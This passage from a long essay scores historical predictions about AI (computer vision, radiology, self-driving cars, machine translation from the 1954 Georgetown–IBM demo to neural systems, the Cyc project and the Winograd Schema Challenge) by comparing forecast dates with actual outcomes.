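The ratio is large mostly because Papert allowed so little time. If he had allowed a full year, it would fall to 46, though he would have been wrong by almost the same number of years. The ratio also depends on the choice of test. ImageNet's 1,000 categories and uncontrolled photographs go well beyond a "vocabulary of known objects" in a laboratory. In 1999 David Lowe published a method for finding particular known objects in cluttered scenes, even when they were partly hidden. A scorer who accepted that method as sufficient would get 33 years and a ratio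 of 198.

Papert was also setting goals for a team, and a supervisor may set a goal without expecting the team to reach it. He gave no probability of success. Failing to reach cups by August would show that he was badly overconfident if he had thought success nearly certain, but it would not count against his judgement if he had given it one chance in ten. The memo is good evidence that a capable researcher underestimated vision, since he would not have assigned tools and cups to the second month of work if he had expected them to take decades. The 1973 proposal is much better evidence of overconfidence, even though its ratio is far smaller. By then the same group had worked on the problem for seven years, and it still thought a three-year delay would be surprising.

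### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

The success of learned vision soon led to new, bold claims. At a conference in Toronto in October 2016, Hinton said people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

By a narrow test, his prediction came true on time. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google and elsewhere reported in Nature that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in 500 past cases. Using the five-year date, that gives a ratio of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. But this was only a benchmark on old images, and radiologists in a clinic also compare earlier scans, advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

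The best trial evidence comes from a randomised study of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In one group, AI software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and then one or two radiologists read each examination. In the other, two radiologists read each examination without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading the images by 44 percent.

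So the software is useful, and it reduces the number of readings a screening programme needs. But the trial did not test Hinton's claim directly, because radiologists took part in both groups. Demand for radiologists has not collapsed either. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

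That defence is reasonable for the forecast but not for the advice. A doctor who began specialist training in 2017 would have qualified in the early 2020s, and hospitals still needed that doctor in 2025. Stopping training would have been right only if software had taken over nearly the whole job, which is a much stronger claim than predicting that it would read images better.

### Promises of self-driving cars

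Besides seeing the road, a driverless car must predict what other road users will do and choose a safe response. Many driverless cars also use radar and laser range-finders as well as cameras. Still, failures of perception are among the main obstacles to driverless cars, and companies have made many promises about them with specific dates.

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford said in August 2016 that by 2021 it would be mass-producing cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride services. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

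Brin's forecast came closest, with a ratio of 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, in 2022 and has still not fulfilled its promise, so its ratio is at least 10 ÷ 5, or 2. These overruns are much smaller than those of the 1960s and 1970s. The forecasters already had working prototypes and mainly needed to make them reliable in rare situations.

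Driverless travel is now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo was in 14 cities in September, after it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it dropped the remaining restrictions on who could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). It then added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

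The service's limits count as failures against a forecast of cars driving "anywhere". Waymo carries passengers only within areas it has chosen and prepared for. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which affects the cost more than the ability. In November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways after they entered construction zones, and called them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Roadworks are hard for the same reason that cluttered desks were in 1970. Cones, signs and temporary lanes come in countless arrangements, and a driver has to understand what they mean as well as see them.

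### What vision models still get wrong

Many current systems combine vision with a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. They can describe most everyday scenes well, but they have made mistakes that few adults would. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, such as by giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models were right only about 17 percent of the time, usually because they gave the normal number instead of the one in the picture. Such errors came from relying on prior knowledge over the image, whereas the programs of 1970 had too little knowledge of the world to interpret camera images.

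Reading an analogue clock has also been surprisingly difficult for AI models. On ClockBench, a test from September 2025, people read about 89 percent of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read about 13 percent. BabyVision, a benchmark published in January 2026, uses puzzles that rely very little on language, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting a small difference between shapes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, scored 49.7 percent, below the level of six-year-old children, while adults averaged 94.1 percent. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

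## Scoring the claims about machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters and officials in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card, and a few seconds later a printer produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The story made front pages across the United States and is the source of the often-repeated claim that machines would master translation in "three to five years".

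### How the demonstration worked

Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, wrote the language rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them for the company's 701 computer. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the dictionary had about 250 entries. Some were whole Russian words and others were stems or endings, and each had at most two English equivalents. Number codes attached to the entries determined which of six rules the program applied. One rule reversed the order of two words, and another copied an entry's translation. The other four chose between two equivalents by checking for a code on a nearby entry.

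The newspapers' favourite example was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program handled it as follows:

1. *Vyelyichyina* has one equivalent, so the program copies out "magnitude".
2. It splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-*, which can be "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. A code on the stem tells it to check the next entry for the number 221 (take the first equivalent) or 222 (take the second). The ending carries 222, so it takes "angle".
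3. The ending *-a* can be "of" or nothing. The program checks the entry before it for the number 23, does not find it, and so prints "of" and moves it in front: "of angle".
4. *Opryedyelyayetsya* has one equivalent, "is determined".
5. The stem *otnoshyenyi-* can be "relation" or "the relation". The program looks ahead for the number 25, finds it on the ending of the next word, and takes "the relation". The ending *-yem* adds "by" in front.
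6. *Dlyini* and *dugi* become "of length" and "of arc" in the same way as "of angle".
7. *K* can be "to" or "for", and a code on *radyius-* selects "to". The ending *-u* could supply another "to", but *k* carries the number 23, so the program leaves the ending blank.

The output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program had handled a real difference between the languages, since Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition. But it had not really chosen between the meanings "coal" and "angle." The Russian forms, *uglya* and *ugla*, are spelled differently, and were ambiguous only because Garvin had cut both words down to the same stem.

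Only two verbs in the set were truly ambiguous. One was *yavlyayetsya*, for which the dictionary listed "appears" and "constitutes". The program chose between them using a code on the preceding word, and "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears". That produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the program would also have chosen "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director.

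The organisers had picked all sixty or so sentences in advance. None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Hutchins judges that the chemistry sentences followed a few patterns that would have worked with new nouns, but the more impressive general sentences depended on codes written specifically for them. When Georgetown later received government money to continue, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

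### Who promised what

People at the demonstration made at least three forecasts with nearly the same dates. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, made the one about translation itself. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), he said that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in and get an English one out. By "functional areas" he seems to have meant technical fields such as chemistry or medicine, each with its own dictionary.

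Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said that the company would design a machine specially for translating, and that it should be ready in three to five years (Plumb, 1954, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, New York Times). Plumb added that the Georgetown scholars believed they could complete their "literary" part, the language rules, by then.

Dostert also predicted a machine that would read printed Russian, so that nobody would have to punch cards. Ubell (1954) reported in *It's all done by machine*, in the New York Herald Tribune, that Dostert thought this was "possibly three to five years" away.

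The reporters made stronger predictions. Kenny (1954), in *Robot translates nimbly*, wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating "all languages with equal aplomb" within a few years. Ubell wrote that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", choosing the right senses of "taxied" and "apron". No other newspaper printed this prediction, and Hutchins thinks it was probably Ubell's own. Even Hutchins summarises the mood as a belief that systems "capable of translating almost everything" would exist within five years, which is more than Dostert is quoted as predicting.

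The two equipment forecasts are easy to score. The US Air Force had IBM's Mark II translation equipment in full operation by February 1964, so Hurd's ratio is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. Ray Kurzweil's reading machine, which could read English print in many typefaces, appeared in 1976. If it counts as the text reader Dostert forecast, his ratio is 22 ÷ 5, or 4.4. His translation forecast is harder to score because the possible tests give dates decades apart.

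### "The box was in the pen"

The best-known argument that machines would never translate well came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to study machine translation, the first appointment of its kind. By the end of the decade the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers, many of whom aimed for fully automatic translation as good as a skilled person's. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this goal unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

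His argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. It concerns a short story: little John was looking for his toy box, and finally he found it. "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where children play. Bar-Hillel's reasoning has five steps:

1. To match a qualified translator, a machine must choose the right sense of "pen".
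2. The surrounding words do not settle the matter. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen.
3. The choice therefore requires knowledge of the world as well as of language.
4. Nobody can give a machine that knowledge.
5. Sentences like this will turn up sometimes, even if rarely, so a translation of high quality will always need a human editor.

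Bar-Hillel supported the second step with the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, but "pen" means something different in each, so a method that only checks which words occur nearby must get one of them wrong.

For the fourth step, he considered his colleagues' usual suggestion of putting the knowledge into the machine. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly worth discussing. People also know far more than anyone could list. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and no one had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to do so in the same circumstances.

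The fourth step failed. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia, and nobody wrote one adequate for translation. But language models learn a great deal about boxes, pens and children during training, because such knowledge improves their predictions. Current models translate "pen" correctly in his story and can also make the inference about the chairs. The second and third steps have held up well. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel was right that this works only for a reader who already has background knowledge, but models were able to get that knowledge from other documents.

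He came close to allowing for this. In the main paper he wrote that machines that could not learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported the view of a growing minority, himself included, that the field was unlikely to get out of its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach". That view was correct, but he was wrong to claim that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

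Two of his warnings have held up better than his conclusion. The first was about what he called the 80% fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a program that settles 80 percent of the words has done 80 percent of the work. It is similar to what critics of AI later named the first-step fallacy. If a program settles sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four, 3⁴, or 81, possible sentences remain. He expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort already spent. The second warning was about output that is smooth and grammatical but sometimes wrong. Readers would have few clues to the errors, so he thought clumsy output with the alternatives marked would be safer. This became a practical problem more than fifty years later, when machine output became smooth.

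### The ALPAC report

By the early 1960s the sponsors were losing patience. Kay (1973) recalled that many people had obtained government money by promising high-quality automatic translation "in a very few years". In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had questioned Minsky's bets in 1961, chaired the committee.

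ALPAC (1966) compared the Air Force's system, whose output people edited before anyone used it, with ordinary human translation:

| Service | Cost per 1,000 words | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Publications Research Service (freelance translators) | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days |
| Outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Air Force machine with human editors | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days, or 44 if urgent |
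| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | not given |

More than 70 percent of the machine's cost came from editing the output and assembling the final pages, so a faster computer would have saved little. Unedited output was hard to use. In one test with physics documents, readers of the raw output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Comprehension was still 13 percent lower when the output was edited.

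ALPAC also printed samples of machine translation, including an article on space biology that mentioned "cages of different fabrics in culture". The writer had meant cells of different tissues, but the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric". Another system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Bar-Hillel had described errors of this kind, and these came from real scientific text.

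ALPAC also found no need for translation machines. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

ALPAC's judgement of its own time was mostly right, and much better than the forecast of a panel of experts who in 1964 had expected automatic translators by the early 1970s. ALPAC thought a sudden success very unlikely but acknowledged that no one could rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was sure that fully automatic translation would come but called the date "anybody's guess".

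The ALPAC report unfairly compared its 1964 samples of machine translation with sentences from the earlier Georgetown–IBM system, remarking that the older ones were more readable. Garvin had built that system to translate those few kinds of sentence, whereas the later programs had to translate an article nobody had prepared them for. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this a major flaw. He also argues that the committee's figure of $20 million for government spending over ten years was too high, because much of it went on computer equipment, and that $12–13 million was probably closer.

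ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) did worse as a guide to the field. It considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and overlooked international trade and places with several official languages. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, with computers as a tool. In a statement at the front of the report, Pierce proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on this, arguing that small-scale experiments had been "seriously deceptive". He was right about scale, but the methods that eventually worked relied much more on large collections of translated text than on better theories of grammar.

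Substantial US government funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. The report was not the only cause, since Georgetown's funding had run out in 1963 and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had also ended before it appeared. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Steady funding probably would not have produced good translation much sooner, because large bilingual texts in electronic form, and computers able to process them, were not available in the 1960s.

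### From counting words to neural networks

In the late 1980s a group at IBM that included Peter Brown, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer tried translating without hand-written rules. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. From matched pairs of sentences, their program estimated how often each English word corresponded to each French one. To translate a French sentence, it then searched for the English sentence with the highest value of

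P(English) × P(French | English)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, which favours fluent output. The second is the probability that the French sentence would be a translation of it, which favours accuracy. Bar-Hillel had warned researchers against expecting much from statistics, but statistical translation was the leading approach by 2006, when Google opened its free translation service. The systems translated phrases of a few words and checked fluency over a few words at a time, so they still tended to translate the "pen" containing John's toy box as a writing pen.

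Neural networks removed much of that limit. In 2014 researchers trained networks to convert a whole source sentence into numbers and generate the translation from them one word at a time. Others added attention, which lets the network give more weight to the relevant source words as it produces each word of the translation. Google adopted a system of this kind in 2016, and its researchers reported that it made 60 percent fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

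### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual judges, scoring one sentence at a time, gave the machine's output and professional translations scores that did not differ significantly.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. When the judges had to pick the more accurate translation of a single sentence, they chose the machine's 50 percent of the time and the human's 41 percent. When they saw whole documents, they chose the machine's 37 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, if a system translates a company's name in three different ways, each sentence may read well, but the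 article will confuse its readers. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back.

These objections refuted the claim of parity, but not the weaker claim that machines had come close. Even in the critics' results, professionals preferred the machine's version of a document more than a third of the time. Its quality had therefore "approached" that of human translators, which refutes what Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962.

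Better evidence of expert-level translation came in 2020, when Martin Popel and colleagues described in Nature Communications a system that translated English news into Czech. Judges who saw the sentences in context rated it better than a professional agency at preserving the meaning, but found the agency's translations more fluent.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken most specialised systems. WMT, an annual contest for translation systems, covered 30 language pairs in 2025, and people judged the output for about half of them. The organisers, Tom Kocmi and colleagues, chose difficult texts and supplied whole documents, because the best systems had become hard to tell apart on easier texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for most of the pairs that people judged. But systems translated poorly into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little text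 online.

Languages with little written text are the main remaining gap, because models learn from text. They may need less of it than researchers once assumed, though. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the strings of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro had roughly matched the person, which is still far from a fluent speaker's level.

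### The overrun ratios

Dostert's "five, perhaps three years" makes 1959 the latest date for his forecast. The ratio depends mostly on whether the test is useful rough output or text of expert quality:

| Test | First met | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rough output in regular use, Russian to English (Georgetown's system at Euratom, a European nuclear research body) | 1963 | 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 |
| Rough output in several languages, open to the public (AltaVista's Babel Fish website) | 1997 at the latest | at most 43 ÷ 5 = 8.6 |
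| Expert level on single sentences of news, Chinese to English | 2018 | 64 ÷ 5 = 12.8 |
| Expert level at preserving meaning in context, English to Czech news | 2020 | 66 ÷ 5 = 13.2 |

ALPAC would have rejected the first date, because it had seen Euratom's output and did not consider it useful. Dostert's words fit the second test best, because he spoke of several languages and of making technical literature quickly available, not of matching a professional's prose. The argument over human parity hardly affects the score, since judging sentences in context rather than singly raises the ratio only from 12.8 to 13.2. For the reporters' version, in which machines translate "all languages" equally well, the ratio is at least 14.4 (72 ÷ 5), because machines still translate languages such as Maasai much worse than Czech.

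## Scoring the claims about common sense

Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box showed that a translator needs knowledge of the world as well as of language. Much of that knowledge is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state because they assume everyone has it. John McCarthy suggested a two-sentence story that shows how much of it there is: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, worked out what readers must know to take it for granted that Wellington heard the news:

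- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and care about it.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it.
- Each person lives for one unbroken stretch of time and cannot be in two places at once.
- News of famous people's deaths spreads widely, especially to their allies and enemies.
- Wellington and Napoleon were famous contemporaries and bitter enemies.
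- European countries were in regular contact with one another.
- Someone saw Napoleon die, or saw his body, and told others, because people are curious and like to be the one who brings important news.

If Napoleon's barber had died there that day, nobody would expect Wellington to know. The list still does not explain why Wellington would be sad about an enemy's death.

### McCarthy's advice taker

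In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed writing such knowledge as sentences in formal logic. A program he called the advice taker would draw conclusions from them, so people could improve it by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. His example was a trip to the airport. The program's facts would include that the speaker is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person can walk around a home and drive around a county. Given the goal of being at the airport, it would deduce that the speaker should walk to the car and drive.

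Bar-Hillel said in the conference discussion that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He objected that "walk to your car" did not really follow from those facts, since a taxi might be cheaper. He also asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would find the few it needed. McCarthy had set no date, so there is no forecast to score. But later projects ran into the problems both objections described. In 1983 McCarthy still thought researchers understood common sense only "very partially".

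### Cyc's estimate of the labour

Doug Lenat thought researchers understood enough to begin, and in 1984 he started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. Lenat and colleagues wrote that AI had long had adequate methods for representing knowledge and reasoning with it, but "no one has sat down and done it". This implied that the project would take hard work rather than insight, though they allowed that some of their ideas, such as those about reasoning by analogy, might fail on a large scale.

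The researchers would first encode about 400 articles, each of a different kind, from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense that each article took for granted. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained workers would then add the other 30,000 or so. For each one, they would copy the most similar existing entry and edit it, for example turning the entry for pewter into one for Britannia metal. The researchers estimated that adding these articles would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day per worker, a rate they called conservative.

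That estimate covered only the data-entry workers. It left out the hardest part of the work, encoding the first half of the common sense, which the researchers were to do themselves, much more slowly. The plan gave no figure for that part. The estimate also holds only if the articles average about one paragraph. The 400 sample articles averaged two and a half, and if the rest were as long, data entry at the same rate would take about 375 person-years, assuming 200 working days a year.

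Later accounts usually quote an estimate of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, which comes from a 1986 Time-Life book. Some sources give Lenat's early estimate as 2,000 person-years. Neither estimate appears in the 1985 plan.

| | Rules or assertions | Person-years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 plan (data entry only) | not given | 150 | not given |
| 1986 estimate, as usually quoted | 250,000 | 350 | not given |
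| Reported in 1995 | about 1 million | 100 | not given |
| Reported in 2001–2002 | about 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
| Reported in 2025 | about 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

The 1986 figures imply that one person would write about 700 rules a year. By 2025 the project had averaged 15,000 assertions per person-year, so its workers were much faster than expected. The project mainly misjudged how many assertions it would need.

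The number of assertions is only a rough guide, because an assertion can be as simple as "surgeons are doctors". Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, called the exact number a red herring. For example, Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One general rule that different occupations rarely overlap, plus a thousand simple facts, made it unnecessary to enter a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

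### One rule and its exceptions

The 1985 plan illustrates the method with a rule from a medical program: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule seems sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. An ordinary expert system has only the symbols, so the rule might as well be "if F083(A,B,C) gives D, then F002(B,C) is true." Nothing in those symbols indicates that a patient might lie about using illegal drugs. The builders could list the subjects people lie about, but they would miss some and would have to revise the list as attitudes changed.

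In Cyc, the expert would also have to connect each term to concepts already in the system, for example by marking the interview question as a kind of query. The program could then infer how the rule might fail by breaking the interview into its component actions, looking up what each one requires, and supposing that the requirement is not met. Communication requires that the listener understand the message and that the speaker want to convey it, and remembering requires an accurate memory. This produces six exceptions that nobody had to write specifically for medicine. The patient may misunderstand the question, misremember the answer or not want to give it, and the doctor may misunderstand the reply, misremember it or not want to ask.

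This was a real advance on ordinary expert systems, but the list of exceptions has no end. The patient might be deaf, for example, and the doctor might take the silence for "I don't know". Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that one could always go a level deeper. They expected the exceptions to become less and less likely. Individually they do, but a program working in the everyday world will constantly meet unlikely situations.

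Context caused similar trouble. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. That is false during heart surgery and in total darkness. The team therefore assigned each assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as adequate light. To use a fact from another context, the program had to include any assumptions the two contexts did not share. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact.

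More knowledge also made reasoning slower. If ten rules could apply at each step of an argument, there would be a million possible six-step chains (10⁶), and with a hundred rules per step there would be a trillion (100⁶). Bar-Hillel had raised this problem with McCarthy. Lenat reported that the team gave up completeness, the guarantee that a program will eventually find every conclusion that follows from its facts. The team also wrote special-purpose reasoning programs for common kinds of problem. Cyc had two of these in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022, so people had to keep adding methods as well as facts.

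### The verdicts on Cyc

Lenat expected that in the mid-1990s, once people had entered the roughly one million axioms it needed, Cyc would start learning largely by reading. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was approaching this point and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". In 2001 he expected internet volunteers to bring the total to 100 million assertions by 2007, but in 2017 it was about 24.5 million.

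Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc made the common-sense inference that they knew each other. A search for shared names or messages might have missed the connection.

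Near the end of his life, Lenat defended the approach mainly as a route to trustworthy reasoning. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, whereas Cyc can show each step of an argument and the source of each fact. They wanted to combine the two. This is a reasonable case for using logic where someone must check the reasoning, but it claims much less than Lenat did in 1985. Wolfram (2023), who also built large symbolic systems, wrote sympathetically about Lenat in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, and held that representing the world usefully takes more than logic. He recalled that when Lenat began, nobody really knew what in AI would be possible "or even easy".

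Other verdicts were harsher. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure in 2015. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Yuxi Liu's conclusion, based on extensive archival research, that the project "has failed" and that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu's conclusion is fair, judged by Lenat's own aims. It is harder to say how much common sense Cyc had, because its developers never entered it in the public benchmarks that other systems used.

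### The Winograd Schema Challenge

To show why machines needed hand-written knowledge, Lenat gave the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the police. He wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions". His example is a variant of one that Terry Winograd published in 1972.

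In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" must be the trophy, since a big suitcase would help. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" must be the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the noun nearest the pronoun, will get exactly one of them right and score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

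Levesque and his colleagues wanted questions that were obvious to people but that a program could not easily answer from word associations alone. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant and people rarely call women carcinogenic.

At first the test seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. In a 2016 contest on related pronoun questions, the best program scored 58 percent, when guessing would have scored about 45. Scores on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences then rose quickly. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reached 64 percent in 2018 by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun and using language models to calculate which version was more probable. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 percent in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model further on tens of thousands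 of similar sentences and reached 90 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people.

Researchers disagreed about what this meant. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. Trinh and Le's system got 84 percent of those right but only 61 percent of the others. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, and scores fell sharply. The sentences had also been online for years, and OpenAI found that nearly half overlapped with the training text of its 2020 model, GPT-3. Removing those sentences lowered GPT-3's score of about 88 percent by only 2.6 points.

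Sakaguchi's group responded to the shortcuts with WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems. A program had filtered out many problems that could be solved through word associations. At first the best systems scored at most 79 percent, while people scored 94 percent, but by 2022 a Google model had scored 96 percent. That year Levesque's co-authors Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Vid Kocijan and others, acknowledged that machines had defeated the challenge but denied that this showed human-like common sense.

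They were right that the test was too narrow to show that a model had the whole faculty. But the results on WinoGrande make it hard to argue that models succeeded only by exploiting shortcuts in the original sentences. The challenge was also meant to resist statistical methods trained on text, and such methods beat it within about eight years.

### Everyday reasoning in current models

Recent tests show that models have a great deal of everyday knowledge but do not always use it. For Global PIQA, published in October 2025, 335 researchers wrote two-choice questions about ordinary physical situations in 116 language varieties. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.4 percent the following month, but some models' accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little written text.

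SimpleBench uses trick questions about objects, time and social situations. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries, and the question is how many whole cubes remain. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the numbers in the question can mislead a test-taker into doing arithmetic. When the test appeared in October 2024, the best model scored 42 percent and a group of nine people averaged 84 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 percent in November 2025.

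A simpler question spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The software company Opper asked 53 models, and only 11 answered correctly on the first try. Most recommended walking because the distance was short. Five models were right ten times out of ten. Of about 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent correctly said to drive, so the best models were more reliable than the public and most were much worse.

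The same gap between having knowledge and using it appears in social reasoning. SimpleToM, a 2024 test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, includes a story about a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps that, unknown to her, has gone mouldy. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the people in such stories were unaware of the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15 percent of the time. When the researchers put its earlier answer about awareness in the prompt and told it to reason step by step, it got more than 90 percent of both the prediction and the judgement questions right.

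Developers have released much stronger models than GPT-4o since these tests. The errors suggest that the remaining problem is mostly reliability. A model that recommends walking to the car wash can usually explain, if asked, that the car has to be there too. Cyc's builders, by contrast, worried mainly about facts missing from the system.

### The scores

The claim that hand-coding would suffice failed, and it was tested more fairly than most such claims. Unlike the Dartmouth plan, Cyc got its decade of funding, and then three more decades of work. It took at least 13 times the 150 person-years of labour planned in 1985 (2,000 ÷ 150), or 5.7 times the more generous estimate of 350. The first ratio somewhat overstates the overrun because the plan's figure covered only data entry. The plan allowed about ten years from 1985, so by 2026 the overrun ratio for time was at least 4.1 (41 ÷ 10).

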